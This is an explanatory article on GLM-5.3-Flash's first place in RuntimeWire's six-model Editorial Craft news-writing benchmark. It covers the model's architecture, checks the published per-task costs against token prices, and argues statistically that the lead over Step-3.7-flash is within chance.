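# GLM-5.3-Flash's First Place on the Editorial Craft Benchmark

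## What was the result, and which models took part?

Editorial Craft is a test of news writing and editing for language models, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. RuntimeWire, a technology news site, gave the test's twelve tasks to six models and published the results on 27 August 2026. GLM-5.3-Flash, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released the day before, came first with a mean score of 0.942 out of 1. RuntimeWire put the cost of running it at $0.0002 per task.

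RuntimeWire is a newsroom where AI agents (language models that carry out multi-step work with little supervision) do most of the research and writing. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the technologist Ryan Merket founded it in May 2026 and is its editor-in-chief.

RuntimeWire reported these scores and costs:

| Rank | Model | Maker | Mean score | Estimated cost per task |
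|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 0.942 | $0.0002 |
| 2 | Step-3.7-flash | StepFun | 0.917 | none listed |
| 3 | Qwen3.8 Flash | Alibaba | 0.900 | $0.0003 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5 (Fast) | Anthropic | 0.875 | $0.0334 |
| 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 0.867 | $0.0011 |
| 6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | DeepSeek | 0.717 | none listed |

A model's mean score is the average of its scores on twelve tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. In total, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 11.3 points out of 12, Step-3.7-flash scored 11.0, and DeepSeek's model scored 8.6. DeepSeek's last place stands out more in these figures than GLM-5.3-Flash's first place, because the top five mean scores are within 0.075 of each other, while the fifth and sixth are 0.150 apart.

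The costs vary far more than the scores. At the listed rates, all twelve tasks would cost about a quarter of a cent on GLM-5.3-Flash and about 40 cents on Claude Opus 5 (Fast). The ratio is roughly 170 to 1, but it could be anywhere from about 130 to 220 because GLM-5.3-Flash's listed cost of $0.0002 per task is heavily rounded. GLM-5.3-Flash was the cheapest of the four models with a listed cost, but it may not be the cheapest of all six because RuntimeWire listed no cost for the other two.

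### Terms

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, and the training software adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Further training gets the model to follow instructions. When a user types a request such as "write a headline for this story", the model builds its answer piece by piece. The choice of each piece usually involves some chance, so the same request can produce different answers.

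The pieces are tokens. A token may be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. In English it averages about three-quarters of a word, so a 600-word news story is roughly 800 tokens long. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their makers, equates 400,000 tokens with about 600 A4 pages on its *GLM-5.3-Flash* page. Developers generally charge by the token, with a higher rate for tokens the model writes than for those it reads, so a single task can cost a fraction of a cent.

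A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. Many benchmarks consist of questions with known answers. One is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Z.ai's larger GLM-5.3 model answers 42.3 percent of them correctly, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

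GLM-5.3-Flash ranks first on Editorial Craft's leaderboard, which has six rows. A rank means little without knowing which other models were included. GLM-5.3-Flash also ranks first on an Artificial Analysis index that combines nine benchmarks, but there it is compared with 173 models in a similar price range, out of 619 models on the site.

Two of Editorial Craft's twelve tasks, the reference-answer tasks, have a single right answer, and a fixed rule scores them 1 or 0. The other ten, the judged tasks, are open-ended, and two competent editors might well disagree about which of two answers is better. For these, RuntimeWire used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, as the judge. It marked each answer from 0 to 10 using a rubric, the written criteria for awarding marks, and RuntimeWire then rescaled the marks to run from 0 to 1. Ten-twelfths of every model's possible score therefore depends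 on GPT-5.4's marking.

### The six entrants

Five of the six models have "Flash" in their names. Google uses the word for the faster, cheaper models in its Gemini family, and several Chinese developers now use it similarly. A Flash model is usually smaller than its developer's flagship. Developers often make Flash models by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

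GLM-5.3-Flash fits the "Flash" label better on price than on size. Z.ai designed it for "ultra-low-cost inference" (running a model after training), according to the company's documentation page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*. But CometAPI, which sells access to models, warns in *Technical Specifications of GLM-5.3-Flash* that "Flash" here does not mean a small model. Z.ai did not make it by distillation either. A post of 27 August 2026 on PyTorchKR, a Korean developers' forum, relays the company's statement that it trained a new base model.

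Z.ai is the international brand of the Chinese company Zhipu, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). Its flagship in August 2026 was GLM-5.3. The Chinese business site TMTPost reports in *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* that Zhipu launched the model on 14 August and opened it to paying developers on 19 August. GLM-5.3-Flash followed on 26 August, and TMTPost's *智谱上线并开源GLM-5.3-Flash* puts its price at a tenth of the flagship's. Developers had already been using GLM-5.3-Flash for about a week. OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, had offered it free under the codename Ox Alpha without naming its developer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). Z.ai then published the model's weights (its parameters), so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it.

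Step-3.7-flash is the least documented entrant. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* lists the Chinese company StepFun as the maker of Step-3.5-Flash, and Step-3.7-flash is presumably that model's successor in StepFun's low-cost line.

Qwen3.8 Flash comes from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, whose language models all carry the Qwen name. It was a current product when RuntimeWire ran its test. On 27 August, the day RuntimeWire published, TechNode reported in a headline that Alibaba had added the model to its QwenWork service. The headline appears alongside TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026).

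Claude Opus 5 (Fast) was the most expensive entrant, with a listed cost per task about thirty times that of Gemini 3.7 Flash, the next most expensive. Anthropic, an American company, sells Opus for demanding work. Opus 5 was a later version than Claude Opus 4.8, the Anthropic model that Z.ai had chosen for its own comparisons a day earlier. "(Fast)" probably means that the same model is served more quickly. Developers tend to charge extra for speed, and if Anthropic did so here, the 170-to-1 cost ratio exaggerates the difference between GLM-5.3-Flash and Opus 5 at its ordinary price.

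Gemini 3.7 Flash belongs to Google's cheaper tier, below the models Google labels Pro, but it was not a weak opponent. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash, at a medium effort setting, beat the full GLM-5.3 on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, finished last with a score of 0.717. It is the economical member of the V4 family, and the suffix 0731 looks like a date, 31 July. The family also includes V4 Pro, which CFi.CN's *GLM-5.3-Flash跻身Pareto最优区 成本效率双突破* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial news site, places among the top models for capability relative to cost. The Flash score doesn't indicate how V4 Pro would have done.

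### Who was absent

No OpenAI model competed in Editorial Craft, although the company's current generation, GPT-5.6, was on the market in versions named Sol, Terra and Luna. Z.ai had compared GLM-5.3-Flash with Terra at launch, SiliconANGLE reported. OpenAI supplied only the benchmark's judge, an older model.

Anthropic had two other strong models that summer, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but neither took part. The test also left out DeepSeek's V4 Pro, Google's Pro models, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and all the Grok models from Elon Musk's AI company. Z.ai's flagship, GLM-5.3, was missing too, although developers had been able to buy access to it for eight days when RuntimeWire published. The test therefore cannot show whether GLM-5.3-Flash is even the best news writer in its own family.

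RuntimeWire's test left out strong models that appeared in other comparisons from August 2026. In a blog post for the company Eden AI, Clément Moreau compared GLM-5.3 with three rivals, none of which was in RuntimeWire's test. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports scores on ExploitBench, which tests attempts to break into well-defended software. Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.5 percent, well ahead of Z.ai's flagship, GLM-5.3, at 54.4 percent and Kimi K3 at 32.2 percent. RuntimeWire's table includes neither Mythos 5 nor Sol, and these scores don't show how either would have placed in Editorial Craft, since skill at breaking into software is a poor guide to skill at writing a headline.

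GLM-5.3-Flash placed first of six models, most of them low-cost. That may be the right field for a newsroom that publishes many automated stories a day, where the price of each one matters. But it is too narrow to show that GLM-5.3-Flash writes or edits news better than language models in general. The one expensive entrant, Claude Opus 5 (Fast), finished below three cheap ones, which is more surprising than the order among the Flash models. Still, that comparison involves only one expensive model, and it finished 0.067 behind first place, or 0.8 of a point out of 12.

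The scores in the table come from RuntimeWire's account of its own test, and nobody else appears to have reproduced or discussed the result. A web search in early December 2026, more than three months after publication, found only RuntimeWire's own pages on the subject. GLM-5.3-Flash got attention elsewhere for other reasons. Z.ai promoted it for coding, office documents and financial research, and a CFi.CN item on 2 September cited its cost relative to capability and its score on an index of agent tasks.

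## What is GLM-5.3-Flash, and what does $0.0002 per task measure?

GLM-5.3-Flash is a very large language model that uses only a small part of itself for each token, which makes it cheap to run. Z.ai was selling it at half price when RuntimeWire tested it. RuntimeWire's estimate of $0.0002 per task is roughly what the prompts and finished answers would cost at that discounted rate. The estimate probably leaves out reasoning tokens, the text a model generates to work through a task before its visible answer, which Z.ai bills like any other output.

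### The release

Before the release on 26 August, Z.ai ran the anonymous Ox Alpha trial on both OpenRouter and the coding tool OpenCode. Z.ai reports on its documentation page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, that the model became the most popular of the week and that Chinese AI chips handled all of its traffic.

The weights carry an MIT licence, which lets anyone change the model, use it commercially and resell it. Other companies soon offered it on their own machines. Rama Adi (2026), in *GLM-5.3-Flash pricing*, a guide for the software company eesel AI, counted eleven providers three days after the release. By November there were 26, according to *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de GLM-5.3-Flash*, Artificial Analysis' Spanish-language page on the model. Each provider sets its own prices and speeds, so a cost estimate depends on which provider the tester used.

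GLM-5.3-Flash has a new base model rather than a compressed version of GLM-5.2, according to a Z.ai statement that CometAPI relays. A base model is the product of the first and longest stage of training. This one was trained on 30 trillion tokens of data that included text and images. GLM-5.3-Flash is the first model in the GLM-5 series that can take images and video as input.

Z.ai's model card, the description published with the weights, links to a technical report on GLM-5. That report dates from February 2026 and has no figures for GLM-5.3-Flash. A contributor to Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, pointed this out when copying the card's scores into a database. The design details come instead from Z.ai's documentation and from *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka.

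### Why it is cheap to run

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. GLM-5.3-Flash has 45 layers. In each layer, an attention step first brings in information from earlier tokens, so the model can connect "she" with a mayor named two sentences before. A feed-forward step then processes each token separately. Most of a model's parameters are in the feed-forward steps.

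The feed-forward step in GLM-5.3-Flash is a mixture of experts. Instead of one big network, the layer contains many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. The name is a little misleading, since nobody assigns the experts subjects and their division of labour develops during training. The model has 320 billion parameters, but only 18 billion of them, about 6 percent, are active for any one token. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so each token needs about 36 billion operations, compared with about 640 billion if all the parameters were active.

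This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may go to different experts and the computer has to keep all of them loaded. Z.ai runs the model with its weights stored at eight bits per parameter, which takes about 320 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer has. A provider can spread the cost of that memory over many customers, so renting the model can be cheaper than running it at home, even though its weights are freely available.

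Z.ai's earlier designs used more active parameters. GLM-4.5 was about as large overall as GLM-5.3-Flash, at 355 billion parameters, but 32 billion were active and it had 92 layers. GLM-5.2 had 744 billion parameters, with 40 billion active, according to Raschka.

The other savings are in attention. With ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A 1,000-token news story needs about half a million comparisons in each layer. A text of about a million tokens, the most GLM-5.3-Flash accepts, would need about 500 billion. The computer also has to store data on every earlier token in the key-value cache, which grows with the text.

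GLM-5.3-Flash uses linear attention in 34 of its layers and sparse attention in the other 11, with no ordinary attention in any layer. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token. The work per token therefore stays the same however long the text gets, but the summary cannot preserve every detail. In the sparse attention layers, a small component called an indexer quickly scores the earlier tokens, and the layer makes full comparisons only with those that score highest. These layers can retrieve a particular name or figure from far back in a document. The indexer itself gets slow on very long texts, so Z.ai merges its entries in groups of four, a technique it calls IndexPool.

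Raschka traces the linear layers to Moonshot's Kimi models and the sparse layers to DeepSeek, both from other Chinese developers. He calls the result a "super hybrid" because earlier hybrids combined one efficient method with full attention, while this one combines two efficient methods.

Z.ai calculates that, per layer, GLM-5.3-Flash needs a third as much attention arithmetic as GLM-5.3 and less than a quarter as much cache. Its cache is still slightly larger than those of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These savings matter most for long documents and for agents with long action histories. Editorial Craft's tasks ask for only a few hundred words each, so most of the cost savings on them come from the mixture of experts.

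Price also depends on what a company chooses to charge. Z.ai reports that its Chinese chips now perform three times as well as they did with the first version of its serving software, and that their cost per token is comparable to that of mainstream Nvidia hardware. Adi thinks Z.ai was also subsidising the launch.

### Its general standing

GLM-5.3-Flash scored 57 at launch on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 led the index with 63 in early August, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Z.ai's flagship scored 60, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 scored about 50 on a chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison. In RuntimeWire's Editorial Craft test, GLM-5.3-Flash ranked ahead of both Opus 5 and the DeepSeek model.

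Z.ai published results of its own, mostly for coding and office work:

- On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 63.4, against 46.2 for GLM-5.2.
- On AutomationBench, which tests multi-step work in business software, it scored 48.8, against 26.2.
- On Z.ai's in-house coding benchmark it scored 29.0 at maximum effort, just behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 29.5.
- On Humanity's Last Exam it scored 55.3. That is well above the 42.3 percent reported for the larger GLM-5.3, so the two figures probably come from different test conditions, such as whether the model could use search tools.

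None of these benchmarks grades prose. They show that GLM-5.3-Flash was a strong model for its price in August, which makes a good result in a writing test less surprising, but they are weak evidence of whether it can write a better opening for a news story than Gemini.

In November its score on the Artificial Analysis index was 28, down from 57, because Artificial Analysis had replaced most of the index's benchmarks with harder ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the new benchmarks, including one that gives an agent up to 500 turns to complete a single piece of office work. Raschka warns that scores from different versions of the index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models, so the two scores are not comparable.

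Comparisons within the new version are more useful. Artificial Analysis reports that GLM-5.3-Flash is four points behind the flagship GLM-5.3, which scores 32 at maximum effort and 23 at low effort. The median for open-weight models of similar size is 23. By then, however, cheap rivals had scored higher. Meta's Muse Ember scored 36 in November, and Artificial Analysis (2026) named it the cheapest model to reach that score. GLM-5.3-Flash is still a capable low-cost model, but it no longer ranks first in its price range, as it did in August.

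Z.ai's later *Model Overview* adds GLM-5.3-FlashX and a version of FlashX for legal work. RuntimeWire's score applies only to GLM-5.3-Flash because it tested neither of the newer models.

### What $0.0002 pays for

Z.ai's list price is $0.15 per million input tokens (those the model reads) and $0.50 per million output tokens (those it writes). The answer lengths that RuntimeWire requested average roughly 340 words, or 450 tokens. At the list price, one such answer costs:

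450 × $0.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.000225

That rounds to $0.0002, before counting the prompt. RuntimeWire's figure could be rounded from anything between $0.00015 and $0.00025. Even $0.00025 pays for only 500 output tokens, which leaves 50 for reasoning if the prompt is free.

But Z.ai was charging less than the list price that week. Adi reports that a launch promotion halved both rates until the end of 9 September, and LLM Reference's *GLM-5.3-Flash on Z.ai* (2026) shows the lower rates, $0.075 and $0.25, in place on 26 August. At those rates, $0.0002 pays for about 800 output tokens, or between 600 and 1,000 allowing for rounding. A 450-token answer leaves the price of 150 to 550 output tokens to cover the prompt.

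At either price, RuntimeWire's figure of $0.0002 per task would cover little reasoning, although RuntimeWire set reasoning effort to maximum where it could. If the model wrote 5,000 reasoning tokens per task, they would add $0.0025 at the list price, for a total of about $0.0027, more than thirteen times RuntimeWire's figure. At the promotional price they would add $0.00125, for a total of about seven times the figure.

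One published test suggests that 5,000 tokens is realistic for a short piece of writing. NC Bench (2026), a site that publishes the cost and duration of individual writing tests, ran GLM-5.3-Flash at maximum effort on 2 September, during the promotion. It asked for the opening scene of a murder mystery in which every sentence had exactly 20 words. The run cost $0.001092, enough for nearly 4,400 output tokens at the promotional rate. It took 86 seconds, and Adi reports that Z.ai's service produced about 49 tokens per second, which gives a similar total of about 4,200. Even if the scene ran to 750 words, or 1,000 tokens, more than 3,000 tokens would have gone to reasoning.

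Counting words is an unusual demand, though, and may have prompted unusually long reasoning. Another maximum-effort run on NC Bench, for several alternative passages of a fantasy novel, cost only $0.000168, enough for at most about 670 output tokens. At low effort, a 200-word comic scene cost $0.000070, almost exactly the price of the prompt and scene without any reasoning. GLM-5.3-Flash can therefore be brief, and a true cost of $0.0002 for a single editing task is quite possible.

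An average of $0.0002 over all twelve tasks is harder to believe. The total would be about $0.0024, and two tasks as expensive as the murder mystery would leave about $0.0002 of that for the other ten combined.

### The same check on the other models

The other entrants' costs show whether GLM-5.3-Flash was an exception. For each model, the table gives the price of a 450-token answer and the maximum number of output tokens that RuntimeWire's figure would cover if the prompt were free.

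| Model and price used | Output price per million tokens | Cost of a 450-token answer | RuntimeWire's cost per task | Most output tokens that would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, promotional | $0.25 | $0.0001 | $0.0002 | 800 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, list | $0.50 | $0.0002 | $0.0002 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Fast) | $50 | $0.0225 | $0.0334 | 668 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, promotional | $3.75 | $0.0017 | $0.0011 | 293 |
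| Gemini 3.7 Flash, half the promotional price | $1.88 | $0.0008 | $0.0011 | 585 |

The Opus price comes from *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)* by Vercel, which resells access to models and confirms that the fast version is the same model at a higher price. RuntimeWire's $0.0334 covers the requested answer and leaves about a cent, enough for 218 more output tokens or a prompt of about 1,100 tokens, but not both. *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (Adi, 2026) reports that Opus 5 reasons by default and that Anthropic bills the reasoning as output. At $50 per million output tokens, 5,000 reasoning tokens would have added 25 cents to each task.

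Gemini's figure is stranger because it is too low to cover even the answer. APIYI's *Gemini 3.7 Flash Is Live at Official Pricing* (2026) lists Google's introductory rate, half the original price of Gemini 3.6 Flash, as $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens. At that rate, RuntimeWire's $0.0011 buys fewer than 300 output tokens. Perhaps Gemini's answers were much shorter than requested, but a wrong price is at least as likely. LM Market Cap's *Gemini 3.7 Flash Pricing* lists the model at $0.38 and $1.88, half of Google's introductory rate. Those prices match Google's discount for batch processing, in which customers submit many requests together and wait longer for the results, as LLM Reference shows. If RuntimeWire took its prices from a tracker like this one, that would explain the Gemini figure.

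Assuming a 700-token prompt, a 450-token answer and no reasoning tokens comes close to reproducing three of the four published costs. Under these assumptions, GLM-5.3-Flash costs $0.0002 per task at its promotional price and Gemini costs $0.0011 at half its introductory price, both matching RuntimeWire's figures. Claude Opus 5 (Fast) costs $0.0295, about 12 percent below the published $0.0334. A slightly longer answer would close that gap, as would a difference in how Anthropic's software divides text into tokens. The 700-token figure is a guess chosen to fit the published costs, so the match doesn't prove the assumptions are right, but it does show that these three costs can be approximated without reasoning tokens.

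Qwen3.8 Flash's token price can be estimated from RuntimeWire's figure of $0.0003 per task. If that covered only a 450-token answer, Alibaba would be charging about $0.67 per million output tokens, an ordinary rate for a Flash model. If it also covered 5,000 reasoning tokens, the rate would be about $0.06 per million, roughly a quarter of Z.ai's promotional price.

### Other explanations

The most likely explanation is that RuntimeWire's costs leave out reasoning tokens, though this is an inference from the arithmetic. The omission could be innocent, for example if the software estimated tokens from the visible text of each prompt and answer and multiplied them by a listed price.

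The costs may be low because the models did little or no reasoning. Z.ai's documentation states that users cannot turn reasoning off on its own service, but other providers offer more settings. Doubleword, one company that runs the open weights, has six levels of effort, from "minimal" to "max". GLM-5.3-Flash might have reasoned very little if RuntimeWire's requests went through a provider that ignored the effort setting or applied a low one. But the costs of Opus 5 and Gemini are just as low relative to their prices, so the same thing would have had to happen with models from three companies.

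A cheaper provider could also explain GLM-5.3-Flash's figure, but it would have to charge less than four cents per million output tokens to fit 5,000 reasoning tokens and a 450-token answer into $0.0002. Adi mentions two providers with prices of about $0.05 per million, but that looks like a blended figure, which averages output with much cheaper input. Artificial Analysis uses a blend of seven parts cached input (repeated text that the provider has already processed), two parts new input and one part output. Z.ai's own promotional rates come to about $0.05 per million on that blend, even though its output price is $0.25.

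The remaining possibility is that GLM-5.3-Flash reasoned very briefly on all twelve tasks, as it did in the cheaper maximum-effort run on NC Bench. Its token use elsewhere makes this doubtful. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that the model generated 150 million output tokens in the launch run of the Intelligence Index, against a median of 64 million for the models it was compared with. RuntimeWire could settle the question by publishing the token counts its providers billed.

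### Measured costs elsewhere

Artificial Analysis includes reasoning in its costs, using the token counts that providers report where available. It prices reasoning, answers, new input and cached input separately. At launch it put GLM-5.3-Flash at $0.09 per task, and the whole run cost $138.02. Output accounts for about $75 of the total (150 million tokens at $0.50 per million).

Z.ai advertised the same result, a score of 57, at $0.045 per task. Artificial Analysis's figure of $0.09 uses the list price, while Z.ai's uses a promotional price that was exactly half. Z.ai marked its figure "discounted", but the discount ended two weeks after the launch, so $0.09 is now the figure to budget from.

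Even the lower figure is 225 times RuntimeWire's $0.0002. Most of that gap comes from differences in the tasks, not from missing reasoning tokens. Many of the index's tasks require an agent to take a long sequence of actions, and the model processes a growing history again at every step, while each Editorial Craft task requires only one short text. By November, new and more demanding tasks had raised the index's cost per task to $0.58, even though Z.ai's list price hadn't changed.

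### What the missing tokens change

RuntimeWire calls its costs directional, meaning that they are a rough guide to which models are cheaper. They correctly show the widest gap, between Claude Opus 5 (Fast) and GLM-5.3-Flash. Opus 5 (Fast) would still be far more expensive if both models wrote 5,000 reasoning tokens per task. But RuntimeWire's ratio of 170 to 1 compares a discounted price for GLM-5.3-Flash with a premium price for Opus 5. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for the newer Opus 5.5 and describes this as 20 percent below Opus 5, which puts Opus 5 at $5 and $25 without fast mode. At list prices, ordinary Opus 5 costs about 45 times as much as GLM-5.3-Flash for the 700-token prompt and 450-token answer. If both models also wrote equal amounts of reasoning, the ratio would be near 50.

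The order among the cheap models is much less certain. GLM-5.3-Flash's $0.0002 and Qwen3.8 Flash's $0.0003 are too close to establish which model was cheaper, because a few hundred extra reasoning tokens could reverse the order. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 is one of the two models without a listed cost, but Willison gives its public price as $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. That is slightly above Z.ai's promotional rate and well below its list rate for output. With equal token use, DeepSeek's model has therefore been cheaper than GLM-5.3-Flash since 10 September.

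A newsroom would spend little either way. At today's list price, a thousand tasks of this size would cost about 33 cents without reasoning and about $2.83 with 5,000 reasoning tokens each. The delay may matter more. At 49 tokens per second, the model would take about 100 seconds to generate 5,000 reasoning tokens before it starts to answer. In November, Artificial Analysis measured an average wait of 84 seconds for the first token of an answer on Z.ai's service, against a median of 22 seconds for comparable models. A faster provider can shorten the wait. Adi reports 273 tokens per second from the data company Databricks, and at that speed the reasoning would take about 18 seconds.

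## Is the lead larger than chance would produce?

The lead is not larger than chance would produce. GLM-5.3-Flash finished 0.025 ahead of Step-3.7-flash, which is 0.3 of one task, and two equally good models could easily finish that far apart on twelve tasks. RuntimeWire published one mean score per model, with no margin of error and no repeated runs. Any estimate of the error has to assume how much the results varied from task to task, because the means don't show it.

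### A lead of three marks

On a judged task, one mark out of 10 is worth 0.1 of a task. GLM-5.3-Flash totalled 11.3 out of 12, so it must have got both reference-answer tasks right, because missing one would have limited it to 11.0. GPT-5.4 therefore gave it 93 marks out of 100 on the ten judged tasks. Step-3.7-flash totalled 11.0. It probably got both reference-answer tasks right too, because otherwise it would have needed full marks on every judged task. If it did, GPT-5.4 gave it 90 marks.

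The simplest way to lead by three marks is to win three tasks by one mark each and tie the other seven. The sign test can check whether such a result is surprising. It ignores ties and the size of each win, and asks how often equally good models would produce a split at least this lopsided. If each untied task is a coin flip, the probability that one model wins all three is:

p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

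The calculation includes the 2 because a clean sweep by Step-3.7-flash would have been just as striking. Researchers usually want p below 0.05 before they rule out chance. Six wins and no losses would give p = 0.03, but that result would require a lead of at least six marks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses this long-established test to check a newer method of comparing models.

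### Tasks, answers and marks

Another editor would have chosen twelve different tasks, and the models would have scored differently on them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set. A reader usually cares about performance on that larger set, meaning how well a model edits news in general, rather than its scores on twelve tasks in August.

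Editorial Craft's twelve tasks may also carry less information than twelve unrelated tasks would if some of them are similar, for example because they test the same skill. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on sets of 100 school maths problems. The standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of the model's score from set to set was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set contained ten variants of each of ten templates.

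The models' answers also vary between runs, so a second run might produce a better or worse headline. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that this variation is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. The comparison covered only tests whose questions have correct answers, so the balance may be different for news writing. Testers can reduce the error from variation between runs by running each task several times and averaging the scores. In an example of Miller's, two answers per question cut the total variance (the square of the standard deviation) by a third, and six cut it by five-ninths. No number of repeats could cut it by more than two-thirds, because repeats don't reduce the variation from the choice of questions.

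A language-model judge can give the same text different marks on different readings. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark 60 scripts of physics essays six times each, at the setting meant to minimise randomness. No script received the same total every time. The totals had a standard deviation of about three marks out of 100, and some scripts varied by as much as 15. Giving the judge a marking scheme barely reduced the variation.

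GLM-5.3-Flash leads by three marks. If GPT-5.4 were equally inconsistent, the difference between two models' totals would have a standard deviation of about 4.2 marks. The marking alone would then put two equally good sets of answers at least three marks apart about half the time.

GPT-5.4 may well be more consistent than that. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave identical marks on all five readings to roughly nine in ten structured physics questions, most of them worth only a mark or two. Editorial Craft's judged tasks are open-ended like the essays, but shorter. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that when two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, marked answers to 29 questions 50 times, the judges' own inconsistency accounted for 44.7 percent of the variance in the marks. RuntimeWire could measure GPT-5.4's consistency by having it mark the same answers again, but this would not reveal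 a systematic preference for one style of writing.

Large benchmarks average out much of this noise. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the same comparison. The verdict changed on 21.2 percent of prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point out of 100, which was still enough to move a model between 7th and 11th place out of 28. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so it would be about seven times as large on ten judged tasks as on 500.

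### Standard error and paired comparison

The standard error is the typical distance between a model's average on a sample of tasks and its average over all tasks of that kind:

SE = s / √n

Here, s is the standard deviation of the model's task scores and n is the number of tasks. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

When two models do the same tasks, a paired comparison is more precise. It takes the difference between their scores on each task and uses the standard deviation of those differences:

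dᵢ = Aᵢ − Bᵢ

SE of the mean difference = s_d / √n

A hard task tends to lower both models' scores. A paired test removes this shared effect by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each task. In Wang's example, HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models' scores must differ by about 11 percentage points for an unpaired test to detect the difference, but by only 8 points for a paired test. Averaging repeated answers as well lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

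Calculating s_d requires the scores on each task. Suppose it is 0.1, meaning the two models typically differ by about one mark on a task. The standard error over twelve tasks would then be 0.1 / √12 = 0.029, which is larger than the lead. A 95 percent confidence interval for the true difference would run from about −0.04 to 0.09, so Step-3.7-flash could be the better model.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a true gap of size δ. With one answer per task, it reduces to:

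n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s_d² / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that really exists, which statisticians call 80 percent power. For a gap of 0.025 and the assumed standard deviation of 0.1, the answer is about 125 tasks. The result depends heavily on the assumption:

| Assumed standard deviation of differences | Standard error over 12 tasks | Smallest gap 12 tasks would detect with 80% power | Tasks needed to detect a gap of 0.025 |
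|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.040 | about 30 |
| 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.081 | about 125 |
| 0.20 | 0.058 | 0.162 | about 500 |

The top row is possible, since three one-mark wins and nine ties would give a standard deviation of 0.045, but even then twelve tasks are too few. Miller's worked example needs 969 questions to detect a gap of 0.03 because it assumes differences that vary more than three times as much as those in the middle row.

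These formulas also understate the uncertainty in small tests. They rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent scores approximately follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 right-or-wrong questions, where they knew the model's true ability. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Paired comparisons had the same problem.

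The standard formula fails most clearly when a model gets everything right. GLM-5.3-Flash got both reference-answer tasks right, so the formula gives an error of zero. One Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. For the same two answers, it gives a 95 percent range of 29 to 99 percent for the true success rate.

### The other places

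If the top five models were equally good, each would have had a one-in-five chance of coming first. We assume that each model's mean has a standard error of 0.03, excluding the effect of task difficulty that all the models share. The expected gap between the highest and lowest means of five equally good models is then about 0.07, because the expected range of five draws from a normal distribution is 2.33 standard deviations. The actual gap was 0.075, and chance would produce one at least that wide about 39 percent of the time.

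With a standard error of 0.02 per model, which is closer to the paired calculation above, five equally good models would show a spread of at least 0.075 about 7 percent of the time. The observed spread is therefore weak evidence that the models differ, and it doesn't establish which one is best.

A range of plausible ranks shows the uncertainty in a model's rank more directly than a range of scores. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) calculate this range by testing each model against every other and counting how many are clearly better or clearly worse. Because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive, they use a stricter threshold for what counts as a clear difference.

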